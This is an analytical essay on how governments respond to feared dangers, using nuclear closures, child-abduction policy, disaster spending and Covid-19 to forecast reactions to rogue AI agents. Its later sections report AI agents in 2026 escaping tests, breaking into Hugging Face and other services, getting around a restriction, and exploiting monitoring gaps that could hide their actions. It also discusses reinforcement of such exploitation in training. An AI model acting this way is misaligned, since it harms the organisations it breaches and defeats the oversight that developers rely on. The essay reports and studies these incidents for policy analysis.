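After Fukushima, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the effects using hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. The paper estimates that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from burning fossil fuels increased the risk of death.

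Other estimates are higher. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* reports costs of $8.7 billion a year from local pollution alone. It values each life at $7.9 million, which implies about 1,100 deaths a year. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) attributes 24,000 premature deaths to the phase-out, but WePlanet is a pro-nuclear campaign group, and the range in the peer-reviewed paper is a better basis for judging the decision.

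Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out was worthwhile. As a rough calculation, if a major accident in Germany would cost €500 billion, the closures, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, would break even only if they prevented one such accident every 60 to 170 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had together operated for about 14,000 years, with two major releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have a major accident about once in 700 years, so an official would have to think Germany's reactors were four to twelve times as dangerous as the world's record implied. If an accident would cost €5 trillion, however, closing the reactors would avoid an expected loss of about €7 billion a year at the same rate, which is near the top of the estimated range for the cost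 of the closures.

Overreacting to one accident can also make the next overreaction look reasonable. The Toulouse School of Economics points out that the benefit of closing reactors depends partly on how a government would treat people near a damaged plant. If it would relocate 160,000 people who would be better off staying, relocating them adds to the expected cost of an accident, which makes closing reactors seem more worthwhile. A better evacuation policy would remove much of that cost for far less money than closing reactors.

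### How much of this was fear

Fear of accidents only partly explains the decline of nuclear power. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, because construction costs and interest rates had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Stricter safety rules after the accident probably raised costs further. Panic therefore doesn't account for every cancelled reactor or every later death from coal smoke, though Neidell and colleagues cite evidence that nuclear closures after Three Mile Island increased air pollution and infant mortality.

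A German government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed to phase out nuclear power about a decade before Fukushima. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself within months when the accident happened. A later government might have closed the same reactors anyway, so some of the cost that Jarvis and colleagues measure might have arrived even without the accident. But fear of radiation, which Chernobyl had greatly strengthened, was one reason for the original phase-out. Forecasters who look only at the weeks after a frightening event would miss that it can revive a policy that a movement has spent decades preparing.

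Uncertainty is a better defence of the officials. Before 2011 they could blame Chernobyl on bad Soviet design. Fukushima showed that a rich country with experienced engineers could lose three reactors at once, so they had good reason to raise their estimates of the risk. But the calculation of one accident in 700 years already includes Fukushima, so that reason alone can't close the gap. Germany also didn't close its last reactors until April 2023, which gave officials twelve years to compare the risk with the harm from burning coal instead.

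### Strangers, and the people children know

Fear of kidnapping by strangers grew in the United States after several widely reported cases. In 1979 six-year-old Etan Patz disappeared on his way to a school bus in New York, and in 1981 a killer abducted Adam Walsh, also six, from a shop in Florida. Campaigners claimed that strangers abducted as many as 50,000 children a year, and dairies printed the faces of missing children on milk cartons.

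Congress responded partly by demanding better numbers. According to Sedlak (2017), the Missing Children's Assistance Act of 1984 led to the National Incidence Studies of Missing, Abducted, Runaway, and Thrownaway Children (NISMART). The Justice Department's Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention (OJJDP) sponsors the studies.

The researchers defined a "stereotypical kidnapping" as one in which a stranger or slight acquaintance takes a child and either holds them overnight, moves them at least 50 miles, demands a ransom, intends to keep them, or kills them. The second study, OJJDP (2002), which dates its results to 1999, estimated that there were 115 such kidnappings a year, or about one for every 600,000 American children.

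*Nonfamily Abducted Children* reports that a much wider category in the same study, abduction by anyone outside the family, included 58,200 children. That category can include a teenager whom an acquaintance holds by force for an hour. The campaigners' 50,000 was therefore close to a real number, but for a different crime from the one parents were imagining. Counts of rogue agents could mislead in the same way. If an official statistic included every program that exceeded its permissions, the public could read it as the number of AI systems that had escaped and were spreading.

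Even the estimate of 115 probably includes cases most people would not call kidnapping by a stranger. Reason, an American magazine, describes one in which a 16-year-old girl ran away to live with an adult boyfriend. The researchers classed him as a slight acquaintance because she had been seeing him for only a few months. The estimate also has a wide margin of error because the studies find so few cases.

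The third study, for 2011, found about the same number of victims, but more of them survived. *Child Victims of Stereotypical Kidnappings Known to Law Enforcement in 2011* (Wolak, Finkelhor and Sedlak, 2016) reports that 92% of victims came home alive, compared with 57% in the previous study. According to the OJJDP's summary, the share of kidnappings that ended in homicide fell from 40% to 8%. If there were still about 115 victims, that means roughly nine deaths a year instead of 46. Parents could fairly say that the alarm achieved something. However, mobile phones and the internet helped police solve two-thirds of the cases, and police would have gained those tools without any new abduction laws.

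One of the main new measures was the AMBER alert, which broadcasts details of an abducted child and often of the suspect's car. The alerts began in Texas after the murder of nine-year-old Amber Hagerman in 1996. In 2007, the criminologist Timothy Griffin and his colleagues examined 275 alerts and found little evidence that they routinely rescued children from life-threatening danger. Children were more likely to return safely when a parent or other relative had taken them, and many of those children were probably in little danger.

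An alert may still be worth sending because it costs little. If an alert takes ten seconds from each of five million phone owners, and their time is worth $20 an hour, it costs about $280,000. If a child's life is valued at $10 million, the alert is worthwhile when it has at least a 2.8% chance of saving one. Alerts about a parent who has kept a child for an extra weekend would often have a smaller chance than that.

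Laws on sex offenders cost more. From 1994 federal law required states to keep registers of convicted offenders, and from 1996 to release information about them to the public. Many states and cities also banned offenders from living near schools or playgrounds. Evaluations have disagreed about registers:

- J.J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff compared changes in state laws in 2011 and found that giving police a register reduced sex crimes. The fall was concentrated among victims who knew the offender, with little evidence of one among strangers. Publishing the register seemed to deter first offences but may have made registered offenders more likely to reoffend.
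- Jeffrey Sandler, Naomi Freeman and Kelly Socia found no effect on arrests in New York in 2008. More than 95% of the arrests for sex crimes were of people with no previous sex offence, whom no register could have listed.

The evidence on residence bans is more one-sided. In 2007 the Minnesota Department of Corrections studied 224 offenders who had returned to prison for a new sex crime, and concluded that a ban on living near schools and parks would probably not have prevented any of those crimes. This suggests that such bans are a misdirected response to sex crimes.

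Most children who suffer sexual abuse know the abuser. In a 2000 analysis of police reports for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, Howard Snyder found that 34% of the offenders against children were family members, 59% were acquaintances and 7% were strangers. The true share of strangers is probably smaller, since children may find it harder to report a family member than a stranger. Abduction has a similar pattern. There were an estimated 203,900 family abductions in 1999, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Kidnapping and Missing Children*, though in 43% of them the child's caretaker knew where the child was or wasn't concerned.

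Public attention did not match these numbers. Sedlak and Finkelhor begin *National Estimates of Children Missing Involuntarily* by observing that the words "missing child" call to mind frightening kidnappings in the national news. The OJJDP gets more requests for new data about abduction by strangers than about any other topic, from policymakers and people who work with children as well as the public. Some of this attention would probably otherwise have gone to abuse at home. This is hard to prove directly, because nobody can count the cases that teachers overlooked while warning their classes about strangers. Campaigns about strangers could also have made some parents more alert to every kind of abuse.

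### What let fear persist as policy

The nuclear power and child abduction scares are well known partly because the restrictions that followed lasted, so they can't be used to estimate how often a scare leads to lasting rules. But a forecaster can identify the conditions that helped those rules last and check whether they would hold for AI agents.

After nuclear accidents and child abductions, officials restricted the sources of harm that were easiest to identify, even when more of the harm came from elsewhere. A government could set a date to close a particular nuclear reactor. Coal smoke was harder to target because it comes from many chimneys, and the death certificates of the people it kills list causes such as heart disease. Similarly, officials had photographs and addresses for registered sex offenders, but abusive relatives were often not on any register.

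An escaped agent is a poor target because it may be running on a rented server under a false name. The AI industry is a much easier target, since the agent's developer has a headquarters, its model has a brand name, and data centres, which many voters already oppose, are as easy to find as reactors. Lasting rules would therefore probably fall on companies and buildings, and they could be strict without making it any easier to find the agent's remaining copies.

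Officials also face more blame for relaxing precautions than for keeping them. A legislator who votes to shorten an offender register will be blamed for the next victim. An official who lets a reactor restart will be blamed for any leak, but nobody will be blamed if an old woman in Sapporo turns down her heating because the reactor stays closed. A regulator deciding whether a company could relaunch a model after an escape would face the same unequal blame, and would have good reason to keep asking for more tests.

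That would work differently if the agent ran on a model that anyone could download. No single official would have approved its release to the person who misused it, and the developer might be in another country. The public might then struggle to find anyone to hold responsible, and pressure for restrictions could fade sooner or shift to the nearest company.

AI measures differ most clearly in whether people notice their downsides. Neidell and colleagues point out that deaths from higher energy prices go largely unnoticed because researchers can estimate them only across a population. The downsides of closing reactors became visible in 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies, and Germany kept its last three reactors running for a few extra months before closing them. Less visible downsides had not changed the closing date.

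People would notice if cloud services went offline for a week, so an order to shut them down would probably be short. The harm from a rule that delayed new AI models by a year would be hidden. If a better model would have helped a chemist find a drug in 2028 instead of 2029, no patient who died in between would know that the rule had delayed the drug. Emergency measures against rogue agents are therefore likely to end too early, while rules on developing AI could last too long, and the same episode could produce both.

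However, AI developers would know exactly what a delay cost them. German utilities also knew what they had lost, and they sued and eventually won about €2.4 billion in compensation, but their reactors stayed closed. Registered sex offenders have almost no political influence. AI companies have more money than either group and can argue that a rival country will not stop, so this condition holds only partly for them. They may be able to get a rule weakened or repealed where the utilities could not.

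Finally, the restrictions had no date by which somebody had to justify them again. Japan's reactors closed one after another for routine inspections, and each then needed fresh approval to restart. Closure became the default, and nobody had to decide whether it should remain so. American law requires some offenders to register for life. Collecting evidence doesn't ensure that restrictions are reviewed. Congress ordered regular counts of missing children, which became the NISMART studies, but didn't require legislators to reconsider anything when the results came in.

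A rule with no review date could do damage faster in AI than in nuclear power. Reactors in 2011 worked much as they had in 1990, so an old rule still applied to roughly the same machines. If a government required special permission for any AI model above a certain level of ability, the rule might cover three companies' products in its first year and ordinary office software a few years later. Its burden would grow each year while people still remembered it as a modest response to one escape. The rule could also become too weak, if agents learned to do the same damage with smaller models below the limit. An expiry date of a year or two would force legislators to notice either change, though an official who proposed letting the rule lapse would still risk blame for the next escape.

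## Why governments often do too little about threats people fear

Fear of radiation and of kidnappers led to restrictions that remained after the evidence no longer supported them. But governments also neglect many dangers that people fear. A weak levee may go unrepaired for decades even though the families living behind it dread every storm. People who expect too weak a response to rogue AI agents think governments will neglect that danger in the same way.

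They argue that officials put off protection against a threat that has done little harm so far, because it costs money now and wins few votes. If the threat spreads, they say, it grows until only drastic measures can work, or none can. When the emergency ends, voters and officials turn to other problems before anyone has paid for protection against the next emergency. Some writers on AI safety add that even a frightening accident would not break this cycle.

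### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether American voters reward presidents for protecting them. Healy and Malhotra combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences. They estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party by comparing each county with itself over time and allowing for the national swing in each election.

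When federal disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 a person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. This was true even of projects that began and ended within one president's term, so the reason can't just be that a later president gets the credit. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters did $16.5 billion of damage a year.

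Healy and Malhotra compared preparedness spending in one period with damage in the next. They estimated that spending 1% more over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the extra 1%, which cost $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage in one cycle, or about $7.37 per dollar. Because flood defences last longer than four years, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar, after allowing for wear and for interest at 4% a year.

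The margin of error on that estimate runs from about $3 to $27 saved per dollar spent. The next project would probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. But even $3 saved per dollar is well above the cost, so the low spending was very probably an under-response.

Only disaster relief that went directly to individuals won votes. Relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. This gives reason to doubt that voters would reward officials for containing a rogue agent, since containment protects everyone a little but gives nobody money directly. After an escape, a government that wanted votes might do better to compensate people whose accounts the agent had emptied than to pay engineers to find its remaining copies.

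Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who were seeking re-election. Spending more on prevention raised a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief, although respondents read that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. In actual elections between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 9 of the 11 prevention measures (82%) that state legislatures put on general-election ballots, compared with about 75% of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. However, some of the 11 votes followed a disaster.

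Both findings can be right, because Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had done, while real voters rarely hear about a flood that a wall prevented. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. If officials underspend because voters don't notice prevention, an official who publicised it could win votes. Healy and Malhotra found weak evidence of this in a federal programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities up to $1 million each in the late 1990s and involved local people in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000 the president's party did about 1.9 points better in participating counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain that.

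The 86% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they wanted safety standards for AI companies may be like the supporters of flood walls. They would approve of the standards, but few would notice whether anyone enforced them.

Disasters draw public attention to prevention, but not for long. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The difference between the two questions exaggerates the fall but is very unlikely to explain all of it. After Hurricane Betsy hit the city in 1965, the federal government began a levee project that it planned to finish by 1978 but had still not finished when Katrina hit in 2005.

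### What Covid-19 is evidence for

People cite Covid-19 as proof that governments do too much and as proof that they do too little, and the pandemic could include examples of both. Britain has examined its response in unusual detail. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the chair, Baroness Hallett, summed up the response as "too little, too late". The UK government advised people to isolate and keep their distance on 16 March 2020 and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. According to modelling that the inquiry accepted, locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

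A rough calculation suggests that the delay was an under-response. Suppose an extra week of lockdown cost £10 billion, about a quarter of what Britain produces in a week. Preventing each death would then have cost about £435,000. If the people who died would otherwise have lived another ten years on average, that is £43,500 for each year of life. The Treasury's guidance values a year in good health at about £70,000.

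The result depends heavily on the figure of 23,000. An article in UnHerd (2025), an online magazine, criticised the inquiry for ignoring peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected deaths. Many people were already staying at home before the law required it, so a model that attributes the whole fall in infections to the order would make it look too effective. If the true figure were half as large, each year of life would cost £87,000, and the extra week of lockdown would be worth its cost only if starting earlier also allowed the lockdown to end earlier. But if people respond that readily without an order, the case for clear advice in February is stronger.

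The inquiry concluded that if the government had introduced the voluntary measures sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. This matters for forecasting the response to a rogue agent because an early under-response may have made a drastic measure necessary. A forecaster who looked only at the extreme steps taken in the last week of March might record an overreaction.

Some of those steps do support the over-response thesis. *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, a briefing from the children's rights group CRAE, describes the decision on 18 March to close schools as hasty and based on limited evidence that it would slow infections. The BBC's *Lockdown could have been avoided* reports the inquiry's finding that the vast majority of children were not at risk of serious direct harm but "suffered greatly" from the closures. Ministers had also not planned how to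 end the lockdown. The inquiry still rejected the claim that the lockdown itself was a mistake. Its findings are consistent with the view that the measures did more good than harm overall, but that at least one of them, closing schools, may not have.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to fear. In early February 2020 few British people had much reason to be afraid of the virus. The slow start therefore shows that a government can underestimate a new threat, but not that it will neglect one that voters already fear.

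The years after COVID-19 are a better test of whether fear leads governments to act, because by then the virus had frightened nearly everyone. Estimates of the extra deaths worldwide range from 15 million to 35 million. Governments have still done surprisingly little to stockpile masks, monitor sewage for new viruses or clean the air in crowded buildings. If a pandemic that kills 15 million people comes once a century, it kills 150,000 a year on average. A $10 billion annual programme that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save 15,000 lives a year at about $670,000 each, without counting any economic losses it avoided. Governments in rich countries often pay several times that to prevent a death on the roads.

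Governments have made some effort to prepare for another pandemic. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. But three months later the US health department cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind most Americans had received against Covid-19. Voters don't seem to have demanded so little preparation. In the survey by Gilens and colleagues, even most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government thought that spending on pandemic preparation before Covid-19 had been too low.

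### Whether a warning shot would change anything

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could alert people to a larger danger. Many people who worry about AI think governments are doing too little now but expect a warning shot to prompt them to do more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubt that public fear would make governments respond strongly enough. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, gives the example of gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident started the Covid-19 pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance that one did should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest experiments,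 which few researchers do and which have brought little benefit. A ban with just a 1% chance of preventing one pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 would save an expected 150,000 lives. By August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such research, but there was almost no international effort to end it.

AI looks harder to restrain than the virus experiments. The people who wanted to continue those were a small number of scientists, often on public grants, whereas some of the richest companies in the world want to keep building more capable AI. The danger from AI is also more abstract. Some people concerned about AI treated pandemic policy after 2020 as a rehearsal for AI policy. When they failed to get even the virus experiments banned, they concluded that governments would not respond sensibly to an AI accident either.

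One reply is that Covid-19 is a single case, and governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. They banned the chemicals that were depleting the ozone layer and destroyed most of the world's chemical weapons. Pessimists answer that these were easy to give up, because substitutes existed for the ozone-depleting chemicals and chemical weapons were of little use against a modern army. Nuclear weapons are a better counterexample, because many governments had strong reasons to want them but only nine countries have them. However, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb and had the power to pressure them, whereas with AI the leading countries would have to restrain themselves.

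Another reply is that governments see AI as a matter of national security and already have tools for dealing with it, such as export controls and research funding. This is a good reason to expect a strong response to a warning shot, but it gives little reason to expect a useful one. A government worried about a rival might react to an escaped agent by paying its own companies to develop AI faster.

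A warning shot might also work without any change in the law, if engineers learned from it as investigators learn from plane crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that NASA could trace the probable cause of the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts, because its engineers understood every component. When an AI model misbehaves, they say, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. This fairly describes how developers deal with a model's motives. But many causes of an escape lie outside the model, such as a stolen password or a badly configured test environment, and engineers can understand and fix those.

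The history of gain-of-function research is good evidence that governments would not stop AI development after a rogue agent escaped, but much weaker evidence that they would let the agent run. The pessimists who make this comparison mostly want to end the race towards superintelligence, which would mean giving up something that companies and governments value, whereas almost nobody would want to keep a rogue agent on the world's servers.

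### How an alarm turns into a patched bug

A warning shot can change policy only if people see it as a warning. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. It had no way to carry out the threats, Microsoft adjusted it, and Sydney became a joke. People who already worried about AI could see a machine threatening people, while others could see a bug that engineers had fixed in days.

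An escape that does no serious harm is ambiguous in the same way. It shows both that agents can get out and that engineers can stop them. Suppose ten agents escape over two years and developers shut all of them down. The developers could reasonably point to their perfect record. But if engineers had a one-in-ten chance of failing to stop each escape, they would still stop all ten about 35% of the time. Officials who relaxed after the tenth would be reading too much into the record.

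Repeated incidents make this problem worse. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI models lied, cheated on tests or tried to escape in laboratory experiments, and they call the public's reaction "a collective shrug". They expect each new attempt to be only slightly more competent than the last, and so to seem like old news. They probably underestimate how strongly people would respond to real harm outside a laboratory, since most of their examples were staged experiments or troubling conversations with chatbots.

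People can also draw the wrong lesson from real harm. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, AI companies might say that bad people had always been the danger and that the world needed better AI to defend itself. They also accept that a minor accident involving a much weaker system could have the opposite effect, because politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use it to justify a ban. Similarly, after al-Qaeda's attacks in 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

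Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome that ban, but it would be a misdirected response to the accident if the agent were still loose. Whether the ban was a good idea would depend on the larger danger, and the accident might provide hardly any evidence for that. A forecaster scoring such a case has to say in advance which threat the response is meant to address.

### Whether a rogue agent would be a convincing warning

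Researchers in AI governance have proposed eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to produce an effective response. They applied them to several kinds of event, but not to a fully autonomous rogue agent. They doubted that a pandemic created with AI's help would produce an effective response, because investigators might never prove that AI was involved. Governments would also want AI's help in developing a vaccine, so the disaster could speed up AI development.

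A rogue agent's grades depend on the details of the case. Suppose an agent leaves its developer's systems and rents servers from several cloud companies with stolen money. For two weeks, engineers keep deleting copies and new ones keep appearing. The agent steals data from a few dozen firms but injures nobody.

| Condition | What it requires | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Uncertain |
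| Timely | It comes early enough to prevent something worse | Uncertain |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Fail |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to be a shared moment | Uncertain |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Pass |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Pass |
| Backlash | It turns people against AI development | Uncertain |
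| Response available | A workable policy is ready, with people to argue for it | Uncertain |

*Likely and timely.* Agents had already escaped from tests by the summer of 2026, so an escape is plausible. Surviving for two weeks while engineers hunt for the agent is much harder, because it needs money and powerful hardware that somebody else controls. Weak agents will probably escape before strong ones do, which would leave time to prepare. But if only a very capable agent can survive for two weeks, the first convincing case might also be the first that nobody can contain.

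Governments tend to respond more strongly to threats that are visceral and sudden. Data theft is hard to show on television. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which was technically impressive but made little impression abroad. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which shut its pipeline as a precaution. The attackers never reached the pipeline's controls, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House intervened. The agent in this case is more like the attack in Ukraine, and its discovery might also be gradual, with one company reporting odd activity on Monday and another on Thursday.

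An escape alone would probably not surprise many people, since American opinion hardly changed after the escapes of 2026. Two weeks of failed attempts to shut the AI down would surprise people who assume that engineers can always turn an AI system off, including some AI experts.

*Attributed to AI.* Attribution is the biggest difference between a rogue agent and a pandemic. The agent itself breaks into the servers, and its developer and the cloud companies have records of what it did. Officials might still suspect a foreign government at first, as participants did in RAND's exercise, and some people would keep believing a hacker was responsible.

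A rogue agent attack could cause a backlash, since there would be a company to blame and no foreign enemy to distract from it. But the company's competitors could offer AI systems that hunt for rogue agents, and banks that had just lost data in an attack might well buy them. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2025 after hackers used its model Claude in a spying campaign. It said the abilities that helped the attackers were also crucial for defence.

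Members of Congress already have kill-switch bills they could pass if an AI agent escaped, an advantage they lack in most emergencies. But a kill switch would not reach machines the agent had rented unless the law also covered cloud companies. Lawmakers in a hurry might pass the bill they had, which might work better against the next escape than the current one.

Multiplying the chances of meeting each condition would make this forecast too pessimistic, because the conditions aren't independent. If the visceral, sudden and unexpected conditions each had a 50% chance and were independent, the agent would meet all three only 12.5% of the time. But an agent that stopped card payments across the country for a day would probably meet all three at once, so the chance of meeting all three could be close to 50%. The most important question is therefore whether the agent disrupts something that millions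 of people use.

Meeting every condition would make a strong response likely, but the response might still be out of proportion to the threat. The September 11 attacks were visceral, sudden and unexpected, Americans knew who had carried them out, and officials had policies ready. The United States then overspent on homeland security for years. Some useful responses don't need all eight conditions. Stopping the development of more powerful AI would require a great deal of public anger, but a cloud company can delete a rogue agent's copies from its servers as soon as it knows they are there.

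## How governments, companies and voters responded to the rogue-agent incidents of 2026

In the second half of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that they had lost control of agents. Forecasters could then study how people responded to real incidents rather than guess from reactor accidents and terrorist attacks. The agents took data and passwords, and the worst of them spent a weekend inside another company's systems. The response is evidence of how people react early in a crisis, when the harm is small and a larger danger is only possible. People might react quite differently to an agent that nobody could stop.

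### What the agents did and whom they harmed

The most serious case began in July as a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Hundreds of agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and advised users to replace their own. It knew by then that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

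OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which does not name them. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, a republished Bloomberg editorial, lists similar incidents elsewhere. One of Meta's models breached an outside service after Meta mistakenly gave it internet access. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its model Claude got into outside systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded several agents acting without permission against real people and organisations.

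By 1 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Not all of these cases were break-ins. OpenAI said that some of its models had only used internet access in unintended ways, and Hugging Face was still the most severe case it had found. Such a broad count can mislead people, as the broad count of abducted children misled parents. But OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of records and expected the review to take months, so it could still find something worse.

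### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI acted sooner than any government and did more. Immediately after the breach, it stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored the work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August, when the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, though smaller runs continued. OpenAI cited the breach and early signs that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company labels critical.

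These measures were aimed at the right target, since the agents had escaped from OpenAI's own research systems. Whether they were worth the money depends on what the next escape might have done. Suppose the July breach cost its victims $20 million and the pause cost OpenAI $500 million. Preventing another breach of that size would not have justified the pause, even if one were certain. But if the pause halved the expected damage from an escape that could do $20 billion of harm, it would break even if the chance of such an escape were 5% ($0.5 billion ÷ (0.5 × $20 billion)). That is a high chance for one company over a few months, but not an absurd one if its next model might be exceptionally good at hacking.

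Before July, OpenAI had neglected a much cheaper precaution, monitoring every run in which its models used tools. It acknowledged this in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment during one training run, and that OpenAI found evidence its training may have accidentally reinforced this behaviour. In a PBS interview with Brangham and Norris on 31 August, the AI researcher Gary Marcus read out a message in which the system had described its own attack as "arguably unauthorized", and argued that a competent monitoring system would have caught it.

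It now estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it watches. If that computing costs $100 million a month, monitoring costs $20 million. If monitoring also halves the harm from a $20 billion escape, the break-even probability of an escape is 0.2% a month, 25 times lower than for the pause. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two measures would probably be large with any realistic figures. The clearest under-response in the episode therefore happened before the public had heard of it.

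OpenAI soon had to stop again. On 20 September a model in training, which was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, got around a restriction and consulted an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. The automatic stop staff expected had not happened, which caused confusion. OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, published while the pause was in force, links the pause to agents that had probed government websites.

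In August OpenAI said that when its most serious alerts went off, staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. In September, stopping a model took about two and a half hours. The delay did no harm because the model had only asked a chatbot a question, but an agent that was copying itself could do a great deal in that time.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with internet access blocked. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other companies use, so they benefited too. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses,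 including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

Public fear doesn't seem to explain much of this. OpenAI based its decisions on its own investigation and on tests of its own model. A worried public may have made the company more eager to announce those decisions, and a company that expects lawsuits and new laws has reason to look careful. Still, the people who had read the logs spent much more on their response than the politicians who had read the polls.

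### What Washington did

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies.

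The bill might not have applied to the breach that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The July breach began inside a test, and Axios reports that an internal research model did most of the damage. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they entered Hugging Face's servers. The September model was also internal and still in training, so the bill would probably have missed that incident too. As drafted, the bill is a low-cost but misdirected response to these incidents, though it might work well against an escape by a product already on sale. Lawmakers could fix most of these gaps by deleting the exemption for tests and covering unreleased models.

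Congress responded more actively in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products might threaten human existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several joint efforts by Democrats and Republicans over the following week. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on their bill for a federal programme to test advanced AI, in a letter that cited the rogue agents that had hacked into public websites and systems. Senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for a kill switch that companies would control. This procedure passes a bill without a formal vote if no senator objects. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Kennedy said that a wider AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms.

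House Speaker Mike Johnson, who controlled the House schedule, opposed a moratorium. He said AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the country its lead over China. President Trump called the danger a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no safety bill had enough support to pass, and several senators said Republicans had barely discussed AI at their policy lunch that day. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess, until after the election.

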